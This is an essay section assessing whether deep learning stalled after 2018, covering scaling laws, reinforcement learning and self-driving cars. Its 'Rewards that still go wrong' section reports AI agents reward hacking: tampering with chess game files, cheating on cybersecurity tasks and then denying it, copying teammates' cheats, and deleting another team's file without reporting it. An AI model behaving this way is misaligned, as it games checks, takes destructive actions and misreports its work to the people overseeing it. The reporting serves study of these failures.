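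Statistical bias later turned out to explain most of the ImageNet drop. To match the difficulty of the two sets, the team had relied on how often human annotators agreed that a picture fitted its label, and such measurements are noisy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) repeated the measurements and corrected for the bias caused by the noise, which left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

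### What a nearly solved benchmark can show

ImageNet was a poor place to look for further gains because the 2017 winner, allowed five guesses per picture, was already within three points of a perfect score. Scores had to level off whether or not deep learning was still improving.

The one-guess score left more room for improvement. In the 2019 results, AlexNet gets 43.5% of the original pictures wrong and a 152-layer ResNet gets 21.7% wrong, so ResNet made half the errors with about twenty times the compute. Piekniewski objected to this sort of comparison because ResNet is a different design. He complained that researchers had to "fiddle with specific architectures" because they could not simply enlarge AlexNet. He was right that they had to change the design, but better designs also achieve more with the same compute, and a chart of compute alone doesn't show that progress. OpenAI's *AI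 and efficiency* reports that the Transformer, a network design from 2017, surpassed a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute.

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had already tested the effect of scale directly. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of data, and let the networks grow along with the data. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

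error ∝ *m*^(−β), where *m* is the number of training examples.

The exponent β was about 0.31 for classifying images with one guess, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.07 for predicting words. Doubling the number of images cut the image error by about 19%, while doubling the text cut the word-prediction error by only about 4%. Better model designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not increase β.

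The Baidu results, published in December 2017, partly support Piekniewski's argument. A network of fixed size does stop improving as it gets more data. One speech network with 1.7 million weights levelled off after about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Network size and data have to grow together, so Piekniewski was right that adding compute without data helps little. But when both grew, the team had not yet reached the point where improvement stops in any real application.

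### Text as training data

Text could supply more training examples than labelled photographs because nobody had to label it. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it, so the text itself contains the right answer. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. This gave them 20 million documents with about 16 billion words, while the ImageNet contest had 1.2 million labelled photographs.

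Most of their networks were Transformers. OpenAI's compute study had mentioned the Transformer only in an appendix on results that needed modest amounts of compute, and the original Transformer had used less compute than a ResNet. Piekniewski was looking at the top of the chart, where the game-playing systems were. The Transformer, the design that would matter most over the next few years, was not there.

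Kaplan and colleagues measured error as "loss". For every token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. When the researchers divided compute well between network size and data, the loss followed this scaling law, a measured formula that links error to training compute:

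*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050, with *C*₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days.

Raising the compute, *C*, a thousandfold multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or about 0.71, which is a reduction of about 29%. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

These are diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote, but steady ones. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of a bend at the upper end. Piekniewski had asked whether a model a thousand times larger was a thousand times as capable. By this measure it is not, but each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the loss still falls by the same fraction.

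The formula could not hold forever, since no model can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it would contradict their own data requirements at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected it to break down by then. They had advised spending most extra compute on size, so that ten times the compute would train a network about five times larger on only twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that size and data should instead grow equally, by a factor of about three each for ten times the compute. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as its predecessor Gopher, and learned from four times as much data with the same compute. It outperformed both Gopher and the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

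The correction shows that the first scaling law fit a limited set of experiments well but was a poor guide to allocating a compute budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats such laws as local and empirical, and adds a constant for the loss that no amount of scale removes. The correction also supports Piekniewski's point that compute needs data to go with it, though he was wrong about where the data could come from.

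### How a small fall in error can bring new abilities

A thousandfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 29%, which is a larger improvement in prediction than it sounds. Kaplan's formula gives a loss of about 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day and 1.88 for a thousand. The model's typical probability for the right next token therefore rises from 7% to 15%. This improvement multiplies with each token, so the model assigns a correct ten-token passage about 2,300 times the probability it did before.

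Much of the loss also cannot be removed, because a writer could have continued in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the loss above this floor would be a more meaningful measure, and their very rough guess was that the floor is 1.7. If that were right, the avoidable loss in the example would fall from 0.96 to 0.18, or by about 80%. What remains to be learned near the floor is also harder. Learning grammar and common phrases helps a model predict many tokens, but it can reliably predict the last line of a calculation only by getting the calculation right. Such lines are rare, so learning arithmetic may barely lower the average loss. In January 2020 this was still a conjecture, and Kaplan and colleagues said researchers needed to check whether lower loss improved performance on real tasks.

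Long tasks offer another reason. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a task in which one mistake ruins everything. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps right with probability *p*^*t*. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate *s* is therefore

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of completing about 693. On a test of single-step questions, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

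The formula supports the case for scale less strongly than it may seem to. At high accuracy, the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so 29% fewer mistakes per step would allow tasks only about 41% longer. Compounding helps to explain why short tests understate progress, but it cannot by itself turn the modest improvements in Kaplan's curve into large gains in task length unless errors on the steps of a particular task fall much faster than the average loss.

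Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more steps. Even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when they had to answer immediately. Models made more mistakes when their earlier ones were in the conversation. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models write out their reasoning before answering fixed it. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons in this way, managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, against 432 for the next best model. The longest runs therefore depended on both scale and reasoning, which models learn partly through reinforcement learning.

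### From GPT-2 to the Riemann hypothesis

In late 2018 Philippe Fournier-Viger thought models able to write sensible text were still very far off. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020.

The belief in a plateau persisted. In December 2020, Tsimenidis restated Marcus's critique in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* and wrote that progress towards human-like general intelligence "starts to resemble a sigmoid", an S-shaped curve that flattens out. His examples were self-driving cars that had come no closer to full autonomy in cities, game-playing programs that only played games, and chatbots that companies were shutting down. Anyone who judged the field by its products in 2020 could reasonably have agreed with him. In March 2022,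 Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, where guessing would give 25%.

Chollet has built his own tests, the ARC-AGI series, whose puzzles require reasoning about unfamiliar patterns instead of recall. When Chollet and colleagues published *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not depend on any single test. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

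The mathematical results of that autumn are harder to attribute to familiarity with a benchmark, because nobody had the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day.

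None of this isolates the effect of scale, because between GPT-2 and the proofs researchers also changed the training data, taught models to reason at length and gave them tools. Chollet's call in 2018 for "something new" therefore looks better than it would have to colleagues who put a more literal faith in size, and his impression of that year may have been accurate for vision. But deep learning did not plateau afterwards, and the experiments of 2017, 2020 and 2022 show directly that larger networks with more data kept improving.

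### What survives of the critique

Marcus's complaint that deep learning's answers cannot be fully trusted has held up better than the claim about scale. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people can answer easily, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four variants in a group four times.

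On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right. On the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen answers to be right, they averaged 85.8%. A model with the same 97% chance on every question would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time, so the best models' mistakes must cluster on certain questions. This resembles Marcus's 2018 description of deep learning systems as doing well on a large fraction of a field yet being easy to fool. The failures are much rarer now, but users still have no simple way to know in advance which questions a model will get wrong.

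Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the exam makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they generally are. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly with pen and paper, and nobody measured how consistent they would have been over repeated tries and variants.

Marcus was also right that deep learning needs a lot of data, though this proved less of an obstacle than he expected. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks learn more from each example, which eased the problem a little, but researchers mostly met the need by finding far more text.

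The 2018 critique still holds most clearly for images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, in which 58% of the questions included an image. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Piekniewski called ImageNet "effectively solved" but added that this did not mean vision was solved, and eight years later it still was not.

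## Whether reinforcement learning had stalled

In February 2018 Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long list of the ways reinforcement learning fails. Irpan (2018) wrote that when people asked him whether the method could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this was the right answer at least 70% of the time. The essay is the most detailed support from that year for the second premise of the winter argument, that reinforcement learning had stalled and its victories in games would not carry over to practical work.

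Irpan did not predict a winter, though, and he meant the "yet" in his title. He wrote that he wouldn't be working on the method if he didn't believe in it, and that he wanted more people to join the field with a better idea of what they were getting into. He said he was pessimistic in the short term but even more optimistic in the long term. Three months later, Piekniewski used the same gap between games and real work as part of his case that a collapse was coming. The two agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about whether the obstacles would last.

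### Irpan's complaints

The system in training, which researchers call the agent, needs a great deal of trial and error. On a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games, the best method of 2017 needed about 18 million frames of each game before its median score matched a human's. That is about 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games most people pick up in a few minutes. DeepMind used 64 "workers" for more than 100 hours to teach simulated bodies to run an obstacle course. If Irpan was right that each worker was one processor, the training took more than 6,400 processor-hours. In 2012, other researchers had made simulated bodies move well without any training, by using the physics simulator to plan each movement.

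The Atari figures also show how fast the method was improving. The previous record for reaching the human median was 70 million frames, set by another 2017 paper, and the well-known 2015 system had not reached that level after 200 million. The method was still very inefficient, but the amount of data it needed fell to a quarter between two papers of the same year, so the field had not stalled.

Irpan's second complaint was about the reward, which has to capture exactly what the designer wants. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI used, the score included points for collecting power-ups, and an agent could earn more by collecting them repeatedly than by finishing the race. In another experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over, which lifts that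 face without lifting the block. They could have rewarded only a finished stack, but an agent that starts with random movements may never stack anything and so have no reward to learn from. Designers therefore had to choose between frequent rewards that an agent could exploit and rare ones that it might never find.

Even with a sensible reward, an agent could get stuck on a poor solution. Irpan showed a simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for moving forward, that had learned to slide along on its back. He guessed that it first learned that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that doing a flip earned a little more. Once it was on its back, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up to run. He considered such dead ends, or local optima, much more common than exploited rewards.

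Results also varied between runs with the same settings. Irpan trained an agent ten times on one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum by choosing a single number, the twisting force. Only the random starting numbers differed, yet three of the ten runs failed. In reinforcement learning, he wrote, "a 30% failure rate counts as working". With supervised training he would have been sure that his code had a bug, but here he could not tell a bug from bad luck without many more runs, which multiplied the computation needed for every experiment.

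Irpan was confident of only two practical uses, both at Google: saving electricity in data centres and designing neural networks automatically. He concluded that reinforcement learning had succeeded where experience was easy to generate, researchers had simplified the problem, and the reward was clear and hard to exploit, or at least came often. In competitive games, an agent could also improve by playing against itself. Few practical problems met these conditions in 2018.

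### Dota 2 and Montezuma's Revenge

In his October 2018 update, Piekniewski cited two games as signs of trouble. One was Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's system had won a first tournament under rules that favoured the computer. After OpenAI lifted most of the restrictions, the next tournament was, in Piekniewski's words, "spectacularly lost to humans". The other was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that he believed no AI had yet solved by a general method.

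The Dota 2 result was reversed less than six months after Piekniewski's post, when the system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI Five was trained in a single run that began on 30 June 2018, so Piekniewski had judged the project while it was still in progress. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) credits the result to existing methods used on a much larger scale. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with four-fifths of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The reward gave credit for intermediate steps such as gathering resources, and subtracted whatever the other team had earned. Irpan distrusted hand-built rewards of this kind, but the researchers' first version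 worked fairly well and needed only minor changes.

The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, a little under half of OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. It also played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). That is nearly five million times the 83 hours that had dismayed Irpan. OpenAI had found a game in which it could generate as much experience as it wanted, but it had not reduced the amount that reinforcement learning needed.

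The victory also had limits. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters, followed hand-written rules when buying equipment, and received data from the game instead of screen images. When OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned more than 3,000 of those games, but it still won 99% of the rest.

Montezuma's Revenge fell within days of Piekniewski's post. Its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, so an agent that moves at random learns almost nothing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

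reward = *e* + *i*, with *i* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

Here *e* is the game's own reward and *x* is what the agent sees. The network *f* has fixed random weights, and a second network, *f̂*, learns to copy its output on everything the agent has seen so far. The copy is less accurate in a new room than in a familiar one, so the bonus is larger there. Earlier methods had rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next, but such an agent can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. The output of *f* for a given picture is always the same, so in principle *f̂* can learn it and the bonus fades.

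The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and scored above the human average. Without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, earlier methods had found about half the rooms. Most of the experiments ran for about two billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play.

On 1 November Piekniewski added a note to his post that OpenAI had apparently solved the game, and in January, after hearing of a similar result from Uber, he wrote that this "settles it for good". If anything, he conceded too much to OpenAI, whose agent finished the first level only occasionally. But the concession did little to weaken his argument, because he had written in the same post that he "could not care less" about results in games, and that the only problem worth solving was Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and moving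 about, are among the hardest for machines. The results in the two games showed that progress had not stopped, but not that it would carry over to anything useful.

Reinforcement learning did go through a lull later. The newsletter Interconnects, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Finbarr Timbers, divides the method's history into eras, including a slowdown after the big game projects, when DeepMind and OpenAI no longer had major work of this kind and reinforcement learning became less prominent. Interconnects dates the revival to ChatGPT, in late 2022.

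### Starting from a language model

The agents of 2018 mostly began with random weights, so they had to learn even basic things, such as running on their feet, by trial and error. Irpan had suggested in his essay that reinforcement learning might work better "just as the fine-tuning step" after a faster method, as in the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it learned from reward. Yann LeCun had made a similar point in 2016 with a picture of a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top.

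Language models made this practical, because a model that has learned to predict text can already produce a plausible answer. If the right answer to a question is ten tokens long, an untrained model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would hit it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts and would almost never get a reward. A trained language model that succeeds once in 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Reinforcement learning can then make that kind of answer more likely.

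OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, took its reward from people's preferences. Human writers first supplied good answers for the model to imitate. Others then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Its prediction, *r*, served as the reward, minus a penalty:

reward = *r* − *β* ln(*π* / *π*₀)

In this formula, *π* is the probability the model now gives to its answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 4.6*β*. The model can therefore improve its answers, but the penalty discourages it from drifting far from ordinary human text. Irpan's 2018 essay gave an example of what happens without such a penalty. Salesforce had trained a program to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure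 of quality, and the program got the highest score with strings of broken sentences.

Reinforcement learning still played a small part in training. In January 2024 Irpan pointed out that imitating good answers, with no reinforcement learning, had been enough for a model with 1.5 billion weights to outperform an untuned one with 175 billion. He credited this finding with making ChatGPT possible. People who worked on learning from preferences told him that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm would do if the preference data were good. This made instability less of a concern, but it also meant that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Irpan had always defended reinforcement learning from scratch as a useful way to compare methods, and had expected reinforcement learning to end up being applied to models already trained by other means. "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it,"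 he wrote.

Reinforcement learning became much more important once the reward came from checking answers. Software can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution, or run tests on a program. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the reasoning in the successful ones more likely. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which learned to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *o1 a technical primer*, describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to train this reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of a similar model, R1, in January 2025.

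In a comment that Irpan quoted in 2018, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". In a 2025 review that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy called training on checkable rewards the new major stage in building language models. The models learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how. Shunyu Yao reached the same verdict in *The Second Half*, writing that "RL finally works" and, more precisely, that it "finally generalizes".

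Most of this follows from Irpan's list of what the successes had in common. Attempts at a mathematics problem are as easy to generate as games of Go, and the reward is nearly as clear. Pretraining on text gives the agent a sensible starting point, so it is less likely to get stuck in a dead end and has far less to learn by trial and error. Irpan's conditions still applied, but the new method allowed practical work in mathematics and programming to meet them.

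Tasks without an automatic check were harder. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, models trained to reason became much better at mathematics, logic and coding during 2025, but this did not suddenly enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this had made him expect human-level AI later than before. Yao's claim is consistent with this if it means that one recipe works for many kinds of task, but not if it means that training on checkable tasks is enough for all the others. Robots are another partial exception. Irpan wrote in 2024 that robot learning had drifted towards imitating human demonstrations, which was easier to work with and made better use of compute.

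By August 2025 the balance was shifting from pretraining toward reinforcement learning. In January 2024 Irpan had thought it hard to justify looking for better reinforcement learning algorithms when the same compute could be used for more pretraining. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reasons that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI now expected more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional pretraining. This inference comes from outside OpenAI, but it is evidence against a stall.

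### Irpan's own forecasts

Two and a half years after his essay, Irpan put numbers on how soon he expected human-level AI, which he defined as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He revised them in January 2024:

| Chance of human-level AI | Forecast of August 2020 | Forecast of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | By 2035 | By 2028 |
| 25% | Not given | By 2035 |
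| 50% | By 2045 | By 2045 |
| 90% | By 2070 | By 2070 |

Irpan moved only the early end of his forecast. He reasoned that human-level AI would still take a long time if scaling stopped working, but not very long if it continued to work. The evidence so far favoured the second case. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards human-level AI would come from compute and half from better ideas. He had raised compute's share to 65% by 2020 and to 80% by 2024.

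In 2020 he had also tried to imagine how human-level AI might arrive soon, to test his own doubts. In his scenario, customers would pay for a useful application, and its success would attract investment to fund larger models. He thought too many things had to go right. "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true," he wrote in 2024. He had also expected that getting a text predictor to act on someone's intentions would be much harder than it sounded, but fine-tuning on examples of instructions turned out to be enough.

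By the time o1 appeared, Irpan had moved to an AI safety team, and his concern had shifted from whether reinforcement learning worked to how it might affect a system's aims. Irpan (2024), in *late o1 thoughts*, compared two imaginary systems of equal, human-level ability. One learns mainly from examples, with a little reinforcement learning at the end, and the other learns mainly from reinforcement learning and search. He thought the first was 5 to 50 times as likely to have the aims its makers intended. He suspected that language models had been so manageable partly because developers had used so little reinforcement learning on them, and that the penalty for drifting from human text had kept them "on rails". He gave no new dates in that post or in *ten years*, an August 2025 post marking his blog's anniversary.

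### Rewards that still go wrong

Irpan's complaint about rewards has held up better than anything else on his list. The US standards agency NIST describes the problem much as he did, saying that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. It did not stop models from becoming more capable, but it makes their work harder to trust.

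Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
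| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Like the agent that tipped the Lego block, it met the stated goal in an unintended way.

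The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. But the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be noise. It suggests that capable agents don't have to cheat often, since some of the most capable models cheat least.

Gray Swan's scores do not establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, because the company tests finished models and does not observe their training. Faisal reports Anthropic research from August 2026 that comes closer to establishing this. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways, whereas the boat that circled for power-ups was a problem only in its own game.

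Models cheat more often when they cannot do a task honestly. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's files or software in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game (Ward 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). The older o1-preview tried to interfere in 36% of its runs. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

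In groups of agents, reward hacking can also spread from one agent to another, a difficulty that Irpan's examples did not have. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The instruction nearly invites a shortcut, so this figure probably overstates how often agents would cheat unprompted. The instruction does not explain the spread between agents as easily. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, and most agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that it had been rejected.

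## Whether self-driving cars would fail

People who predicted a winter relied more heavily on self-driving cars than on any other use of deep learning. The cars had attracted the largest investments, and executives had publicly said which year they would arrive, so anyone could see when a deadline was missed. In May 2018 Piekniewski called them "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's reputation.

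A taxi that could drive itself only most of the time was unlikely to save its owner money. A translation program that gets most sentences right saves a translator time, but a taxi that drives itself for 99 miles in every 100 still needs someone at the wheel for the other mile, and its owner has to pay that person for all 100. The sensors and computers also make the car more expensive than an ordinary taxi. In late 2018 BMW's head of research, Klaus Froehlich, told Reuters that people across the industry increasingly feared they would "waste billions of dollars", a remark that Piekniewski quoted that October.

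### The promised dates

The industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 a car can steer and brake, but a driver has to watch the road. At level 4 it needs no driver within a set area and under set conditions, and at level 5 it can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals in service as a taxi by 2021. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that Cruise, its self-driving unit, would launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019.

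Tesla promised the most. In October 2016 it began selling "full self-driving" as an option that later software would switch on, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The drive did not happen, and in February 2018 Musk said Tesla could have done it, but only with "too much specialized code" that would have worked for a single route. Piekniewski repeated a rumour that the company had tried the trip and could not complete it without about 30 human interventions. Musk then expected the drive by summer, but on 1 August he told investors that it was no longer a priority. On 18 October Tesla removed the full self-driving option from its order pages, saying the option was confusing.

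In April 2019 Musk predicted that in 2020 a million Teslas would be able to drive without anyone's attention. Brooks replied on Twitter that people should count, on 31 December 2020, the Tesla taxis that had no human safety driver, took paying members of the public to destinations of their choice, and shared ordinary streets with human drivers. He correctly predicted that there would be none.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions by executives about self-driving cars, which Brooks collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. This is probably partly because he doesn't call a car self-driving if it can request help from a remote human, but even by a looser standard, most of the promised cars had not arrived by the predicted dates.

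Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, made a much better forecast. In April 2019 he said he expected small-scale deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks cited the 30-to-50-year figure as a sign of how hard the problem was, and a reader added the five-year figure in the comments.

### What the test cars showed

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, events in which a human takes over from the car. Piekniewski pointed out that in the reports for 2017, Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without one. Nvidia was promoting "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, averaged about 5,600 miles between disengagements. Piekniewski saw exponential progress in almost none of the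 big companies' figures, and Waymo's supported him, because its average the year before had been about 5,100 miles. In 2018, however, Waymo's average roughly doubled to 11,000 miles.

These figures measure safety badly. Companies interpreted the reporting rule differently, and cautious test drivers take over more often than bold ones. A company could also improve its average by avoiding difficult junctions, without improving its car. Most takeovers did not prevent a crash, so their number is a poor guide to how many people a car would hurt without a driver to intervene.

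Crash records could not settle the matter either, because no fleet had driven far enough. American traffic kills about 1.1 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, the probability that it would drive *n* miles without a death would be

*P* = e^(−*rn*), with *r* = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile.

If self-driving cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, the chance of their having caused none would drop below 5% only after about 270 million miles. Waymo had driven 10 million miles on public roads by October 2018, so even a perfect record would have shown very little about whether its cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers.

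A bad safety record could be more informative than a good one. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Uber's cars had driven a few million miles, while human drivers average about 90 million miles per death. Uber was also struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions.

According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, the car's radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path for her each time. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking for times when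 the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and had not designed the software to alert the person at the wheel.

Piekniewski thought the car had spent seconds trying to decide what was in front of it when it should have just avoided hitting it. He argued that people swerve around an obstacle by reflex and only afterwards work out that it was a cyclist. These reflexes rely on a sense of space and motion that evolved long before driving, and he thought deep learning had nothing comparable. The findings support him only in part. The sensors detected Herzberg in time, and Uber chose to disable the brakes and give no warning. But Uber presumably disabled the brakes because the car's poor perception would otherwise have made it brake too often for harmless things.

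Companies with better records were also late. In 2018 journalists reported that Waymo's cars around Phoenix had trouble merging onto freeways and turning left. Someone familiar with the company said that on some days a car needed no help, but on others "the edge cases" (rare situations that the designers had not foreseen) "are endless". Waymo launched a taxi service in Phoenix that December, but with safety drivers, and in May 2019 only 400 approved people could use it. Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting whether objects were moving. "Nothing is on schedule," a source at General Motors told Reuters, and in July 2019 Cruise postponed its launch. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive admitted that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive.

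### The sector shrinks

Over the next five years many of the companies closed or sold their self-driving units:

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Drive.ai | Apple bought the start-up, which was about to close |
| December 2020 | Uber | Gave its unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora |
| March 2021 | Voyage | Sold itself to Cruise |
| April 2021 | Lyft | Sold its unit to Toyota for $550 million |
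| October 2022 | Argo AI | Closed after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it |
| December 2024 | Cruise | General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis |

Piekniewski (2021), in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, wrote that Uber had in effect paid Aurora to take its self-driving unit away. He had also heard, but could not confirm, that Voyage had sold for less than its investors had put in. He would not yet call the situation a total bust and admitted that it was taking longer to become one than he had expected. But he was still convinced that the end of the self-driving dream would bring down enthusiasm for deep learning.

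Fortune published *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) on 18 October 2022. Fourteen self-driving companies that had recently gone public had lost an average of 81% of their value. Velodyne, which made lidar sensors, had lost 95%, and Embark, which made software for self-driving trucks, had lost 97%. Oreskovic wrote that the next thing to watch was whether any large technology or car company would give up, and Argo AI closed eight days after the article appeared.

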